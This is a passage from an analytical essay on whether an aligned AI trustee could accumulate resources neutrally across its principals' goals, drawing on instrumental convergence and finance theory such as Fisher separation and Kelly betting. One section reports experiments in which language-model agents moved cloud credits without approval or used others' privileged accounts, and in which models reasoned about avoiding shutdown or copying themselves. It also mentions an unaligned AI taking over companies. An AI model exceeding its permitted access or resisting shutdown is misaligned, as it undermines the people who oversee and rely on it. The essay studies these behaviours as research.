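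A trustee can still compromise between these two kinds of goal. If it takes the position that lets it boost an outcome, the easy-to-please principals get 11/12 of the most they could have had, so ε in the definition of a goal-neutral plan is 1/12, or about 8%. If it takes the other position, the hard-to-please principals lose 5/9, or about 56%. So a plan can be nearly goal-neutral even where no scale of power gives a reason to choose it, but the trustee has to know something about the possible goals to find that plan.

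### Two one-way doors

In other situations there is no good compromise. Alexander Turner described a maze with two one-way doors, each leading to half of the destinations. An agent that goes through either door favours half of the goals at the expense of the rest. Neither door gives more power, because the two sides differ only in how their destinations are labelled. Two agents with independent goals choose the same door only half the time, however many destinations there are.

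Suppose there are five destinations behind each door and their rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A trustee that picks a door and then learns its principals' goal can expect a reward of 5/6, compared with 10/11 if it could still reach all ten destinations. That is an average loss of about 8%, but principals who value only one destination get nothing if it is behind the other door. The trustee could also stay where it is, which would keep every destination open but reach none of them. Whether accumulation is more like the hub or this maze depends largely on how many of its steps the owner can undo.

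### Near-absolute power and rivalry

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility could be in a better position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. Most agents would be tempted by it unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to seek it. He expects convergence to be much less predictive in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power usually means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

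This is a problem for peaceful accumulation as a convergent plan, because an aligned AI that earned money through trade would be operating in the crowded world where Tarsney expects convergence to predict least. The plan that would suit almost every goal is to take control of everything, but most people would forbid their AI to do that. Tarsney adds that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can object to power-seeking in itself, because an agent might object strongly enough to refuse any amount of power.

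One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends who order a pizza together and all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that any one of them could have changed the order, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could get their choice only if the others could not stop them.

Agents can also become rivals when their goals are merely unrelated. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Harris and Suo place two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. Their rewards are independent of each other, but each agent's reward depends on where both of them are. The human agent learns its best policy first, and the AI then learns its own policy in response. Harris and Suo calculate how much power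 each agent has in every possible pair of positions.

The two agents' power was negatively correlated, at −0.54 for short-sighted agents and −0.32 for far-sighted ones, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. When Harris and Suo added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, the correlation became −0.45 in both cases. The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents because both did better by keeping apart. It increased conflict between far-sighted agents because the AI could then trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. These effects may differ in size in other settings, since here the AI can adapt to the human agent but not the other way around.

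High strategy overlap has a downside for a trust that competes with a paperclip maximiser. The same resources help both, so the trust can copy the maximiser's plan, but the two may also bid for the same copper mine.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers could directly test whether strategies overlap by giving copies of one AI agent the same starting funds but different final goals, and recording when their purchases diverge. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares how AI agents with different final goals gather resources, though a few studies come close.

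The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes the most relevant evidence, an auction experiment in which language-model agents with different objectives specialised in different niches. They specialised more clearly when they started with more resources. This counts against a high overlap between their plans, at least in what wealthy agents buy. But bidding for particular items may be closer to spending resources than to accumulating them.

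*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studies agents that manage share portfolios with goals such as raising profits or cutting emissions. Some first pursue an instrumental goal, for 32 or 64 steps in some runs, before switching to their final goal. When agents drifted in the runs that tested only this switch, they almost always described their goal as a mixture of the two. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model, ever stated the competing goal alone. The finding raises a different worry, that an agent might come to treat gathering resources as part of its final goal after a long accumulation phase.

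Other experiments test whether AI systems show instrumentally convergent behaviour at all. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. One shortcut was to move cloud credits from another team without approval, and another was to submit a job under someone else's privileged account. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Because the shortcuts and surroundings varied between tasks along with the models' immediate objectives, the results don't isolate the effect of the goal.

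Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, varied the amount of training instead. They gave the same 76 test prompts to successive versions of one language model, from before and during a stage in which it learned from automatically checked answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding. The share of answers that showed reasoning of the kind instrumental convergence predicts, such as plans to avoid shutdown or copy itself, was 25% after supervised training on example answers and 38% after further training on preferences between answers. During the stage with automatic checking, it peaked at 46% early on and fell to 12% in the final version. These figures are rough, because the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed in only 69% of cases on average, and in 55% at the peak. Even so, the large swings suggest that such behaviour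 depends on more than an agent's final goal. *Instrumental Choices* also supports this, since the models differed widely on identical tasks.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents searched a grid for energy and could share it, reproduce, or attack one another to get more. The researchers gave them all the same basic instructions and no explicit goal of surviving. This design can reveal tendencies agents have without a stated goal, but not whether agents with different goals would gather energy in the same way.

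### When the plans coincide

Two agents with different goals will choose the same accumulation plan if it yields more of every resource than any other plan. A solar panel that is cheaper, lasts longer and produces more power than its rivals suits both a sheep farmer and a data centre owner. The comparison has to cover everything either of them might care about, including time, land and risk. Efficiency improvements sometimes meet this condition, but neither option does in a choice between building panels and building computer chips, because more of one means less of the other.

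Two agents with different goals can still choose the same plan if they can exchange resources at known rates. Suppose that plan X yields 10 units of energy and 2 of computing, while plan Y yields 4 of energy and 6 of computing. Without exchange, an agent that wants only energy chooses X and an agent that wants only computing chooses Y. If they can swap the two resources one for one, X is worth 12 units of either and Y is worth 10, so both choose X. If a unit of computing trades for three units of energy, X is worth 16 units of energy and Y is worth 22, so both choose Y. The exchange rate determines which plan is best for both agents, and their goals affect only what they do with the resources afterward.

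Agents with different goals can choose different plans if they don't know the rate when they choose. Suppose that both think there is a 60% chance that the rate will be one for one, and a 40% chance that computing will cost three times as much as energy. The agent that wants energy expects 13.6 units from X and 14.8 from Y, so it chooses Y. The agent that wants computing expects about 9.3 units from X and 8.9 from Y, so it chooses X. They have the same information and beliefs, and neither is more cautious than the other. Their plans differ because a high price for computing helps the first agent, which will sell computing, and hurts the second, which will buy it.

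The two agents can also choose different plans if they lose resources when they trade. At a known exchange rate of one for one, both still choose X as long as fees and delays consume less than a third of what they swap. Above a third, the agent that wants computing does better with Y. If nobody will sell what an agent wants, it has to choose the plan that yields that resource directly.

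## When can investment decisions be separated from the owner's wishes?

Two agents that can swap energy for computing at a known rate with no transaction costs choose the same plan, even if one wants only energy and the other only computing. The Fisher separation theorem, from Irving Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930) and Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision* (1958), is a similar result about swapping money this year for money next year. It is the classic separation result, a theorem that gives conditions under which the best investment does not depend on the owner's preferences. If those conditions held for an aligned AI, it could pick investments for people without knowing what they wanted the money for or when they wanted it.

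### Invest first, then borrow or lend

Suppose an owner has 100 this year, and a project is certain to turn 60 of it into 90 next year. Anyone can borrow or lend as much as they like at 10%. The 90 has a present value of 90/1.1, or 81.8, because 81.8 lent today would grow to 90. Subtracting the cost of 60 leaves a net present value of 21.8.

An owner who wants to spend everything this year still gains from the project. Investing the 60 leaves 40 in hand, and the owner can borrow 81.8 and repay the loan with the 90, which gives 121.8 to spend now. A patient owner invests the same 60, lends the other 40 and has 134 next year.

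| What the owner wants | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Everything this year | 100 | 121.8 |
| The same amount each year | 52.4 a year | 63.8 a year |
| Everything next year | 110 | 134 |

All three owners take the project, and it makes each of them 21.8% better off.

Economists draw this with money this year on one axis and money next year on the other. A curve called the production frontier shows the combinations the owner can reach through projects alone. It bends because the owner takes the best projects first and later ones return less. A straight market line shows the combinations the owner can reach from a given point by borrowing or lending, and its slope depends on the interest rate. In Fisher's account, the owner moves along the frontier to the point where it just touches a market line, then along that line to the combination they prefer.

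At the touching point, the last unit invested returns exactly the market rate. If investing an amount I this year yields f(I) next year, and r is the interest rate, the condition is f′(I) = 1 + r, which doesn't depend on the owner's tastes. A second project that turned 20 into 21 would fail this test, since lending the 20 at 10% would return 22. The HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* explains that Hirshleifer recast the procedure as a two-stage budget. It follows that the choice of projects doesn't depend on how the owner finances them either.

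Fisher's example is a piece of land that its owner could mine, farm or plant with trees. The mine would yield $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it ran out after ten years. The farm would bring in $450 a year for ever. The forest would yield nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and after that $500 a year for ever.

| Use of the land | Present value at 5% | At 4.5% | At 4% |
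|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 |
| Farm | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 |
| Forest | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 |

At a market rate of 5%, the mine is the best choice even for an owner who wants a steady income. That owner can lend out most of the early proceeds and draw $455.50 a year forever, compared with $450 from the farm. At 4.5% every owner should farm, and at 4% every owner should plant trees. A trustee can therefore choose the best use by looking up the market rate, even if it has no way to find out how patient its principals are.

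### When borrowing costs more than lending earns

The theorem requires a single interest rate for borrowers and lenders. Suppose lenders still earn 10% but borrowers pay 60%. The impatient owner can now borrow only 56.25 against next year's 90, which makes 96.25 with the 40 in hand. Keeping the original 100 is better, so this owner refuses the project. The patient owner never needed a loan and still takes it. An owner should refuse the project only if they want to spend more than 88 this year.

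Fisher accepted that people who cannot borrow freely may have to choose investments according to their own preferences. Someone who owned only young forests and could not mortgage them would have to give some up or starve, however valuable the timber would one day be. Hirshleifer concluded that when borrowing and lending rates differ, no rule can identify the best investments without taking into account when the owner wants to spend.

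*Investment decisions reconsidered* (Puu and Ruiz, 2008) argues that this was too pessimistic. It proposes valuing a project at every combination of the borrowing and lending rates, because the owner may be in debt or in credit in any year. If every value is positive, every owner should accept the project, whatever their income or patience, and if every value is negative, every owner should refuse it. A project with payments on 11 dates has ten intervals, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, values to check.

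The project that turns 60 into 90 spans only one interval and returns 50%. Every owner should take it if both rates are below 50%, and no owner should if both are above. The owner's preferences matter only when one rate is below 50% and the other is above.

Even then, a trustee that must choose before it knows its principals' wishes can compare the possible losses. With loans at 60%, taking the project leaves the impatient owner with 96.25 instead of 100, a loss of just under 4%. Refusing it leaves the patient owner with 110 instead of 134, a loss of about 18%. Taking the project is therefore nearly goal-neutral between these two owners, although the impatient owner would do slightly better without it.

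### Price-taking and complete markets

Fisher also assumes price-taking, meaning each person is too small to affect prices or the interest rate. Suppose instead that the impatient owner is so large that borrowing against the whole 90 drives up the rate and brings in only 54. The project would then leave this owner with 94, so keeping the 100 is again better.

Size has a similar effect in markets for goods. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give the example of General Motors. Shareholders who also buy cars may want the company to keep its prices low even if this reduces its profit, while shareholders who work there may want high wages.

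Suppose one company makes all the chips of a certain kind, at a cost of 2 each. Customers would buy four at a price of 6, or eight at a price of 2. Owners who have no use for the chips prefer the higher price, which earns them 16 instead of nothing. If the owners are also the only customers, whatever they overpay comes back to them as profit, so they are better off with the low price and twice as many chips. A company with many rivals would not have this choice, because it would have to sell at the market price.

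The theorem also needs complete markets, in which people can trade every good in advance, for every date and every way things might turn out. Hart and Zingales note that when some of these markets are missing, shareholders will disagree about what a company should do.

The agent that wanted energy and the agent that wanted computing disagreed over plans X and Y because computing might cost the same as energy or three times as much, and neither agent could fix the price in advance.

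Now suppose they can trade promises of energy in advance. Either can buy a promise of one unit that pays out only if computing turns out cheap for 0.6 units of guaranteed energy, or one that pays out only if computing turns out expensive for 0.4. At these prices, X's output is worth 13.6 units of guaranteed energy and Y's is worth 14.8. Both agents therefore choose Y and sell in advance whatever output they don't want.

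### Owners who care how the money is made

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money within the law and ordinary ethics, and leave wider social aims to individuals and governments. On this view, shareholders who dislike pollution can spend their dividends fighting it. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separate from the business, as with gifts to charity. But a company may do harm that its owners cannot cheaply undo. Walmart shareholders who worry about mass killings might achieve more by stopping the company from selling high-capacity magazines than by spending its profits on gun control.

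In their numerical example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution that falls on other people. Each owner gives this damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ has to be more than 5/6. If the dirty option made less than $100, every owner would reject it. If it made more than $160, every owner would accept it, because the extra profit would exceed the damage. Owners' values affect the decision only between those two figures.

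If someone could undo the pollution for $30, the investment decision could again be separated from the owners' wishes. Owners who had favoured the clean option could choose the dirty one, pay for the clean-up and still have $120. Friedman's argument therefore requires that the harm from every project can be undone at an affordable price, and Hart and Zingales doubt that this is true of drilling for oil.

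Hart and Zingales recommend that shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. People who have not settled their final goals could still vote on methods, such as whether their AI may build power stations on wetlands. But Hart and Zingales concede that if owners' social preferences vary enough, voting may work badly and maximising market value may be the best practical aim. This gives some support to having a trustee simply make money for a large and divided public.

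Competition for control can push companies towards owners who don't care how they make money. Suppose such a buyer offers $120 for the clean company, which is worth $100 under its present policy, and plans to pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell, even if most would have voted against the change. The new owner then switches to the dirty option and makes $150. Nobody profits by doing the opposite, because a buyer who paid $150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would lose $50.

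Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and add that American law and companies' own defences have made such takeovers much harder. An unaligned AI with money might attempt the same kind of takeover of human-owned companies, though this extends their argument beyond human investors. But in *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales also describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce market value.

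### When everyone holds the same risky fund

Once returns are uncertain, owners can also disagree about how much risk to take. A second result, called two-fund separation, limits the effect of this disagreement. It goes back to James Tobin's work in 1958. Under this result, investors who can choose between a safe asset and many risky ones should all hold the risky ones in the same proportions, as if through a single fund. Their attitude to risk affects only how they divide their wealth between this fund and the safe asset.

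Suppose there are two risky assets whose returns are unrelated. Shares in a solar company have an expected return 6 percentage points above the safe rate, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 20 points. For a chip company the figures are 3 and 10. An investor values a portfolio at its expected return minus a/2 times the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, and a is larger for more cautious people. The share of wealth to put into each asset is then

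(expected return above the safe rate) / (a × variance).

This comes to 1.5/a for the solar company and 3/a for the chip company, so every such investor holds twice as much of the chip company as of the solar company. A cautious investor with a = 9 puts half of their wealth into this mixture and keeps the rest safe. A bold investor with a = 3 borrows an amount equal to half of their wealth and puts both the loan and their own wealth into the same mixture. A trustee could therefore assemble the fund without knowing how cautious its principals were. It would still have to decide how much of the fund to hold, and finding the right amount over many periods is a further problem.

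The result again depends on investors being able to borrow. If nobody can borrow, the bold investor puts 40% into the solar company instead of a third. An investor who doesn't mind risk at all puts everything into it, because its expected return is higher.

These investors are a special case because they care only about the average return and the variance. Stephen Ross, in *Mutual Fund Separation in Financial Theory*, works out which patterns of returns allow investors to choose among a few funds, whatever their preferences. Normally distributed returns, which follow a bell curve, are the familiar example. David Cass and Joseph Stiglitz (1970), in *The structure of investor preferences and asset returns, and separability in portfolio allocation*, instead work out which utility functions produce separation.

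Their condition concerns risk tolerance, which is −u′(W)/u″(W) for an investor who gets utility u(W) from wealth W. Separation holds for every pattern of returns only if risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth, m + bW. Two investors with the same beliefs will then hold the same risky fund if they have the same b, even if m differs. The value of b is 1 for log W and 1/2 for −1/W, so investors with these two utility functions may need different funds.

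Suppose three futures are equally likely: bad, middling and good. Investors can buy contracts that each pay out in only one future, at prices in the ratio 36 to 9 to 4. An investor with utility log W chooses wealth in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9 across the three futures, and an investor with utility −1/W chooses 1 to 2 to 3. The increases in wealth from bad to middling and from middling to good are therefore in the ratio 3 to 5 for the log W investor and 1 to 1 for the −1/W investor. Buying more or less of a fund scales both increases equally, and adding cash doesn't change them, so no single fund combined with cash can suit both investors.

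Needing a reserve does not by itself require a different fund. A third investor, who needs at least 10 to survive and has utility log(W − 10), keeps 10 in cash and puts the rest into the first investor's fund.

Fund separation also assumes that investors want only wealth. But a trust that plans to buy farmland might hold land shares to protect itself against a rise in land prices, a reason that doesn't apply to a trust that plans to buy chips.

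### From a small fund to most of the economy

The separation theorems are about human investors and companies, so applying them to AI is an inference. A small AI-managed fund in an ordinary stock market would meet most of the conditions fairly well. Its trades would hardly affect prices, and if its principals wanted money early, it could usually sell shares instead of taking out an expensive loan. A paperclip maximiser with an equally small fund and the same information would value most ordinary projects the same way. The two funds might still grow at different speeds, because the Fisher theorem covers only which projects to take, and each owner still chooses how much to save.

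The theory does little to explain how investors learn about projects. Robert Merton (1977), in *On the microeconomic theory of investment*, does not try to explain how individuals and firms acquire the information they need. An AI that knew more than its rivals might invest quite differently from them, but the difference would come from its knowledge, not its goals.

Markets are also far from complete over long periods. An investor can rarely lock in the price of energy or computing even a few decades ahead, so a trustee investing for the distant future has to guess which of them its principals will need.

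The conditions are hardest to meet in Christiano's contest, where humans hold 99% of the world's resources. Even one of the 99 groups would be large enough to move many prices, and together the groups would be almost the whole market. Fisher points out that society as a whole has no one outside to trade with, so it can change the timing of its income only by changing how it uses its capital, not by borrowing.

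A landowner takes the interest rate as given and uses it to choose between a mine, a farm and a forest. For society as a whole, people's impatience and the available investments together determine that rate. A small trustee can therefore use the market rate to invest well without knowing how patient its principals are. A trustee for nearly everyone cannot do this, because the right rate depends on how patient its principals are, and they may not have decided how patient to be.

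Calculating present value also requires prices. Fisher's landowner could compare crops, timber and ore because each had a known price. A larger fortune can't make up for the loss of something that nobody will sell, such as a wild river after someone has dammed it. If the principals might want such a thing, their trustee has to protect it while it still exists.

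## Does maximising long-run growth suit every goal?

Two-fund separation lets a trustee build one risky fund for many owners, but someone still has to decide how much of each owner's wealth to put into it. Over a long series of investments, growth-optimal (or Kelly) investing seems to settle the amount regardless of the owners' tastes. It means choosing the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. An investor who does this will almost surely end up richer than one who uses a substantially different strategy. If more resources help with nearly any goal, it seems that nearly every agent should invest this way.

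### The gambler with a private wire

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler whose private wire brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the original odds. The teams are equally matched, so he can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything he has on every game. If it is wrong 40% of the time, betting everything on every game still maximises his expected wealth, but he will almost certainly go broke.

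Suppose he instead stakes a fraction f of his capital on each game. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run he wins 60% of his bets, so the logarithm of his capital grows per bet by

g(f) = 0.6 · log(1 + f) + 0.4 · log(1 − f).

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. He should stake 20% of his capital, which will then grow by about 2% per bet and double roughly every 34 bets. If he stakes more than about 39%, his capital shrinks in the long run even though every bet is in his favour.

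The logarithm appears in Kelly's analysis because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly insisted that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. His argument depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

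Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake a fixed fraction of their wealth. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed rivals to change their stakes in response to past results. He proved that the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to a rival's almost surely grows without limit unless the rival's strategy becomes close to Kelly's. Under a mild technical condition, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a very large target.

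### Ahead almost surely, but not best on average

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big...* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson grants that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will end up richer than him with a probability that approaches certainty. He still rejects the strategy and prefers to follow his own tastes for risk.

An agent whose value is linear in wealth, so that twice as much is twice as good, should stake everything on every flip of the 60% coin. After ten bets its expected wealth is 1.2^10, or 6.2 times the start, compared with 1.48 times for the Kelly bettor. But it ends with nothing unless it wins all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6% and would leave it with 1,024 times its starting wealth.

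So the Kelly bettor is ahead in 99.4% of cases but has far less wealth on average, and more bets widen both gaps. With each bet, the linear agent's chance of survival is multiplied by 0.6 and its fortune if it survives doubles, so its expected wealth grows by 20%. Whether a strategy is "almost surely ahead in the end" depends only on how often it beats another, while its expected value also depends on by how much.

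Other agents should stake less than Kelly. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, written η here, which is 0 for the linear agent and 1 for an agent that values the logarithm of wealth. An agent with constant η stakes the same fraction of its wealth however rich it is and however many such bets remain. At η = 2, the agent values wealth W at −1/W, and its best stake on this coin is about 10% of its wealth.

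| Risk aversion η | Value of wealth W | Best stake | Growth of average wealth per bet | Growth in a typical long run per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W | 100% | 20% | Ruin |
| 1/2 | √W | 38% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | log W | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | −1/W | 10% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The agent with η = 2 would gain nothing from betting the Kelly stake. The average of 1/W after one bet is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, the same as if it had not bet, and this holds after any number of bets. The median Kelly bettor has 7.5 times their starting wealth after 100 bets, yet this agent would be indifferent between making those bets and not betting. With its own 10% stake, it would value the same 100 bets as much as a certain 2.8-fold gain.

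Rare bad runs explain this. The coin has about a 3% chance of winning no more than 50 times in 100, and exactly 50 wins would leave the Kelly bettor with 13% of the original money. Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) prove a general version in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over long horizons, an agent with constant η should choose what Kelly would choose if one particular frequency of good and bad outcomes were certain. That frequency is more favourable than the typical one when η is below 1 and less favourable when η is above 1. On the 60% coin, the agent with η = 2 bets as Kelly would on a coin that wins 55% of the time.

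Limiting how good or bad wealth can be does not remove the effect. Eden and colleagues show that agents with such bounded utility can also base their choices on frequencies that become vanishingly rare.

### What Kelly's defenders answer

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, concedes most of this. He agrees that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is best only for those who value that logarithm, and doubts that Kelly's followers ever claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a Kelly investor can do badly over any finite period. He reports a simulation in which investors start with 1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. The table compares full Kelly betting with betting half the Kelly stake, over 1,000 runs each.

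| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Runs that ended ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The unluckiest investor using the Kelly rule lost 98% of their money despite making 700 favourable bets. Ziemba defends the rule on practical grounds, saying that many successful investors have used it or, more cautiously, bet a fraction of what it recommends.

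Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, defends the phrase "in the long run". If one portfolio has a higher expected logarithm than another, then from some point on it will almost surely stay ahead forever, and Markowitz thinks it fair to say that it does better in the long run. He adds that this does not tell someone with a finite life and bills to pay which one to buy. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* points out that people who maximise some other utility will almost surely end up with less of it than if they had followed Kelly. Counterintuitively, this is true even of the linear agent. But Samuelson's reply still holds, because the linear agent chose to accept a near-certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

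Another defence avoids utility altogether. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* uses the logarithm to find the growth rate that one investor experiences over time, rather than the average over many imaginary copies of that investor. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices were close to logarithmic when gains multiplied their wealth and close to linear when gains were added to it. This evidence about how people bet does not settle how an agent should bet if it wants as many paperclips as possible on average.

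*Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in a footnote that the Kelly criterion is not optimal for every investor, even in the long run. By then the point was no longer controversial enough to need a longer discussion.

### Splitting the fund

A trustee that doesn't know its principals' attitude to risk might choose the Kelly stake as a compromise between boldness and caution. Certainty-equivalent wealth would then grow more slowly than it could have for every principal without logarithmic utility. After 100 bets, principals with η = 2 would have the equivalent of 36% of the best they could have had, and principals with linear utility would have less than a millionth.

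The AI could instead divide the money into two halves at the start and never move money between them. On each bet, it would stake 10% of one half and all of the other. Whichever attitude to risk the principals turn out to have, they would get at least half of what the best plan would have been worth to them, whether there are 100 bets or 10,000. The split therefore causes a one-time loss rather than a lower growth rate. Eden and colleagues study splits of this kind, though for a single investor who both fears ruin and hopes for enormous wealth, not for undecided principals.

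Half is still much less than nearly all, and the bold half of the fund will almost certainly be worthless after a few dozen bets. Linear principals should be content with that, so anyone who isn't content is not linear.

### When what counts is a share of the total

In Christiano's contest, humans care about what fraction of the universe's resources ends up serving them. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, find that the Kelly rule maximises relative wealth only under certain conditions. The investor's initial share of wealth strongly affects how far the best behaviour departs from the Kelly rule.

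The 60% coin shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent wants the largest expected share of total wealth after a single bet, and everyone else keeps their money in cash. Its best stake is 10.1% of the combined wealth of all parties, or everything it has if it owns less than that. An agent with half of the total therefore stakes 20.2% of its own money, almost exactly the Kelly amount. Humans with 99% should stake only 10.2% of theirs, and an AI with 1% should bet everything. The two sides may gamble very differently even if they have the same goal, because they start with different shares.

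This seems bad for humans, because a small rival would take risks that they should avoid, but Breiman's work implies that they need not copy the rival. He proved that the ratio of a rival's wealth to a Kelly bettor's cannot rise on average. For example, after ten bets on the same coin, the all-in bettor has a 0.6% chance of being 165 times as rich as a Kelly bettor who started with the same wealth, and otherwise has nothing, so the ratio still averages exactly 1.

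So if the humans bet their 99% by the Kelly rule, their expected share stays at 99% or higher, however the AI bets. The argument requires both sides to have the same information and access to the same bets at the same odds. Unlike in Taylor's copying result, the humans do not need to find out what the AI is doing.

### Who survives in a market

Large investors also change the odds. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins with the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 argument that those who make profits survive in an economy, whatever their reasoning or motives. For goal-neutral accumulation, it matters whether such a market also selects for a particular attitude to risk.

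Kelly had noticed that when the track takes no cut, a growth-maximising gambler ignores the posted odds and divides all his money in proportion to his own probabilities. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and bet all of it on the 60% coin each round. Their bets go into a common pool, which they share in proportion to how much each bet on the side that came up. One knows the true odds and puts 60% of his wealth on heads and 40% on tails. The other thinks the coin is fair and puts half on each side. If the first toss is heads, the first investor gains 9% and the second loses 9%. If it is tails, the first loses 11% and the second gains 11%. Over many rounds, the better-informed investor's wealth grows about 2% a round relative to the other's.

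Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, if all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, those who bet on correct beliefs in this way end up with all the wealth. Attitude to risk matters because an investor who knows the true odds but bets everything on heads is wiped out by the first tails. *Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach* (2020) describes a related rule for markets in which the competitors set the prices. If an investor uses this rule, the expected logarithm of their share never falls from one round to the next.

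The result changes when investors choose how much to save. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied complete markets, which Fisher's theorem needs. If total resources stay within fixed bounds, survival in these markets depends on beliefs and patience, not attitude to risk. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) summarises the 2006 version as implying that the survivors' beliefs all converge on the truth.

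Two investors in such a market trade until an extra unit of income at each date, in each outcome, is worth the same to both relative to its price. If they have the same beliefs and patience, those factors cancel out, and the ratio of their marginal utilities (the value each puts on one more unit to spend) stays constant. If one investor's spending fell towards zero while the other's did not, that ratio would change without limit. So both survive, however bold or cautious they are. If one of them is persistently wrong about the odds, the ratio drifts and that investor's spending falls towards zero. Greater patience can make up for some error, because a patient investor saves more.

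An investor can survive without keeping its share, and the fixed bounds matter a great deal. Suppose two investors in a growing economy agree about everything except that A has η = 1 and B, the more cautious, has η = 2. They will keep cA/cB² constant, where cA and cB are the amounts they spend. If each spends 1 at first, then A spends 100 and B spends 10 when total spending reaches 110. When it reaches 10,100, A spends 10,000 and B spends 100, so B's share has fallen from a half to about 1%. This happens because B's needs are closer to being met, so it chooses to spend earlier and gives up more of the distant future.

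AI systems would presumably accumulate resources in a fast-growing economy. A trust that perfectly followed the wishes of easily satisfied people could therefore end up with a negligible share of total wealth. Whether those people should mind depends on whether they wanted a share of that wealth or a particular amount.

### What a long horizon makes irrelevant

Some differences between goals do fade with time. Suppose the earlier investor with utility log(W − 10), who needs at least 10 to survive, starts with 12 and can bet on the 60% coin once a year, while all the money also earns a safe 5% a year. To be sure of having 10 at the end, the investor has to set aside the present value of 10 and can then stake 20% of the rest.

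| Years left | Set aside | Stake as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.52 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 6.14 | 9.8% |
| 50 | 0.87 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 19.9% |

With a century to go, this investor invests almost exactly like someone with no minimum need. This pattern is called a portfolio turnpike, because long-term investors resemble drivers from different towns who take the same motorway for most of a long journey. Jan Mossin found it in 1968 for utilities of this type, and Hayne Leland extended it to a wider class in 1972. In 1983 Gur Huberman and Stephen Ross tied it to how marginal utility behaves at very high wealth. Over long horizons, the best early policy depends on little more than the investor's relative risk aversion when rich.

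The turnpike result depends on growth that the investor can rely on. Without the safe 5%, the investor above would have to set aside the full 10 no matter how many years were left. Eden and colleagues similarly contrast the turnpike results, where growth or discounting moves the investor towards high wealth, with their own model, where ruin remains possible and attitudes at both extremes of wealth matter.

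This simplifies the task of a trustee with a long accumulation phase. The trustee needs to know how quickly extra resources lose their value to people who already have a great many, but not what its principals' minimum needs are or how they would feel about being moderately rich.

### Goals that never fill up and goals that soon do

Final goals can differ about as much as possible on that question. Someone who wants as many happy lives or paperclips as possible may value the billionth star as much as the first. Such a goal is linear, so its risk aversion stays at zero. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life for everyone now alive would probably have enough after a small part of one galaxy. If the unmet part of the goal shrinks in proportion to 1/W, risk aversion approaches 2, and the best stake on the coin falls to about 10%.

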